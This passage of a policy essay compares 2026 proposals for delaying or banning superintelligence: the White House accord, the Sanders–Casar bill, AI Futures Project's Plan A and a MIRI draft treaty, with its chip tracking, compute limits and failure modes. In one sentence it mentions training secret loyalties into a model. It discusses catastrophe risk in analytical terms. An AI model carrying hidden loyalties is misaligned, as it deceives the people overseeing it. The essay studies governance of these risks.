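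The White House chose self-regulation through its Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei called it only "a start".

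Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, and the two countries are setting up a hotline to report incidents. These are modest steps towards trust between the two governments whose cooperation a halt would most need. But Condon reports that Trump thinks fears of AI are overblown and has ruled out "putting on brakes".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. A company that broke the law could lose its right to exist, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

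The proposed ban defines superintelligence very broadly. The proposal's summary includes AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. This is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. The magazine *Reason* argued that the ban would criminalise AI already in use. A narrower definition would be easier to defend but might miss systems that fall just short of it.

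Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it. It will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January. Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

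### Two plans for an international agreement

The most detailed plan for delay is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have instead drafted an international prohibition. Both plans depend on the United States and China.

| | Plan A | The MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | No superintelligence until people can build it safely, possibly for decades |
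| First steps | A US–China deal, chip tracking and monitored data centres | A US–China coalition finds existing chips, tracks new ones and recruits other states |
| Later steps | Rapid growth in the early 2030s, then a pause at the level of human geniuses to work on alignment | Inspectors monitor chips and research until the danger has passed |
| Limit on training | Joint regulation that prevents a runaway intelligence explosion | None above 10²⁴ calculations, and only with approval above 10²² |
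| Research | Open to all, except for model weights | Banned if it advances general AI or weakens verification |
| Enforcement | Each side can reach the other's newest computers if the deal collapses | Sanctions first, then stronger measures to disrupt a project |
| Weakest point | Open research could spread a very efficient algorithm | Research bans have to hold for decades |

### How Plan A could fail

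Plan A's openness is meant to stop a company from hiding a dangerous breakthrough or a government from training secret loyalties into a model. Axios' *First look* quotes co-author Kokotajlo as saying that outsiders could then "check the AI company's homework". But outsiders could also copy the company's research. In the forum discussion of the plan, one critic argues that researchers will probably find and publish an algorithm that can produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic would rather restrict what researchers may tell one another.

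Kokotajlo replies that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Plan A does include measures to slow progress in algorithms, and another participant in the discussion estimates that about 90% of that progress depends on large amounts of compute. Secrecy also has a weakness, because if the American and Chinese governments both knew of a very efficient algorithm, neither could be sure that the other had not run it in secret.

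According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan would track 98.5% of chips. If the world has 60 GW of AI data centres at the end of 2026, the untracked 1.5% comes to 0.9 GW, almost as much as the largest single site. The tracked chips would still outnumber the hidden ones by about 66 to one, so projects under the agreement should stay far ahead of a secret one. Scher and colleagues object that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They are right if a fixed amount of compute is enough to build superintelligence, regardless of how much others have.

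Time is also limited. Developing the verification technology would take one to two years, and the plan assumes that in about ten years people will be able to build up compute that nobody can track.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan works out how each side would monitor the other but not how they would make decisions. If inspectors found that a data centre had used more compute than it declared, somebody would have to decide whether this was an accounting error or a secret project, and whether it justified ending the deal. Two governments could disagree about this even if they had the same evidence.

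The authors don't expect their plan to be adopted. Rodriguez and Cox report that they give it a 5–20% chance, and put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% even if it is adopted. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the plan is adopted and catastrophe is avoided.

### How a prohibition could fail

The MIRI draft would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 outside monitored sites. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them take

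10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years, to reach the limit on training. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, could in theory do it in 15 minutes. Inspectors therefore have to know what the chips in a large data centre are doing, as well as where they are.

The draft lets these data centres stay running so that people can keep using existing AI. As a result, a government that abandoned the agreement could start a forbidden training run almost at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more to respond, but they judge the milder plan more politically acceptable.

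The restrictions on research are harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. That is feasible for a few years, but new people can learn the skills, and ideas are easy to share. If research continued at its past rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after a year and to less than one after three. By then, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. A single discovery could also force the limit down faster than the past rate implies, since the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

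The paper proposing the agreement admits that the political will for it doesn't exist. It suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions later. This fits the history of arms control, but each year of preparation also means there are more chips to find and better algorithms to contain.

### Rivalry, intrusive powers and lost benefits

The common objection that China would win if the United States stopped is strong against a unilateral halt, given Scher and colleagues' estimate of a six-month American lead, but weaker against a joint agreement, under which China would stop too. The MIRI draft would still cost the United States its lead, as its authors admit, so an American government would sign only if it feared superintelligence more than it valued being ahead. Even a government without that fear could gain from studying verification now, since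 it might want an agreement later and would need years to prepare one.

Others fear that the powers needed for enforcement, such as tracking chips and watching researchers, could help a government suppress dissent. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict some nuclear research. That comparison works best for large data centres, which few people own, and is much less reassuring if enforcement has to reach home computers. A halt is therefore least intrusive if it starts early, before that becomes necessary.

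A halt would also sacrifice AI's benefits, or at least delay them. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing models and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Aguirre proposes "Tool AI", which could speed up medicine and science without combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. These systems would preserve some of the benefit, but nobody knows how much.

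How long it is worth waiting to build superintelligence depends on how much the wait improves the odds that it goes well. Suppose it has a 70% chance of going well if people build it now, and that if it does, it would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years.

| Wait | Share of the benefits lost | Chance of success needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | More than 71.4% |
| 10 years | 20% | More than 87.5% |
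| 30 years | 60% | Not worthwhile even if success becomes certain |

The figures are invented, and they assume failure means only losing the benefits. If failure could mean extinction, or if benefits to later generations count, much longer waits become worthwhile. But the table shows why someone can support a short delay and reject a long one without contradiction.

### Delay and permanent prevention

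There is much better evidence that people can delay advanced AI than that they can prevent it forever. OpenAI and Anthropic have each stopped work for weeks, and governments have restricted other technologies for decades. We can't infer from these cases whether every capable state would refuse superintelligence permanently. But even a ban that would eventually fail might still last ten years.

Suppose an agreement has a 3% chance of collapsing each year. The chance that it lasts ten years is

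0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%,

but the chance that it lasts 50 years is only about 22%. The same agreement could be a good way to gain a decade and a poor way to prevent superintelligence for good.

The proposals also differ on whether and when to allow superintelligence. Under Plan A, people would build it in 2040. The 2025 statement and the MIRI draft would allow it once certain conditions are met, which might take decades. Only the Sanders–Casar bill is meant to be permanent, but a later Congress could repeal it.

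A pause in training can also delay AI progress by less time than the pause lasts. If companies kept buying chips and improving their algorithms during a two-year pause, they could make up much of the lost progress soon after it ended. Limits on chip production and research would prevent some of this catching up, but they cost more and need more enforcement.

How people use a delay matters as much as how long it lasts. Researchers could use it to test alignment methods, and institutions could train staff who can work without AI. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would prepare for a longer one, since governments can end a pause early more easily than they can restart one that has collapsed.
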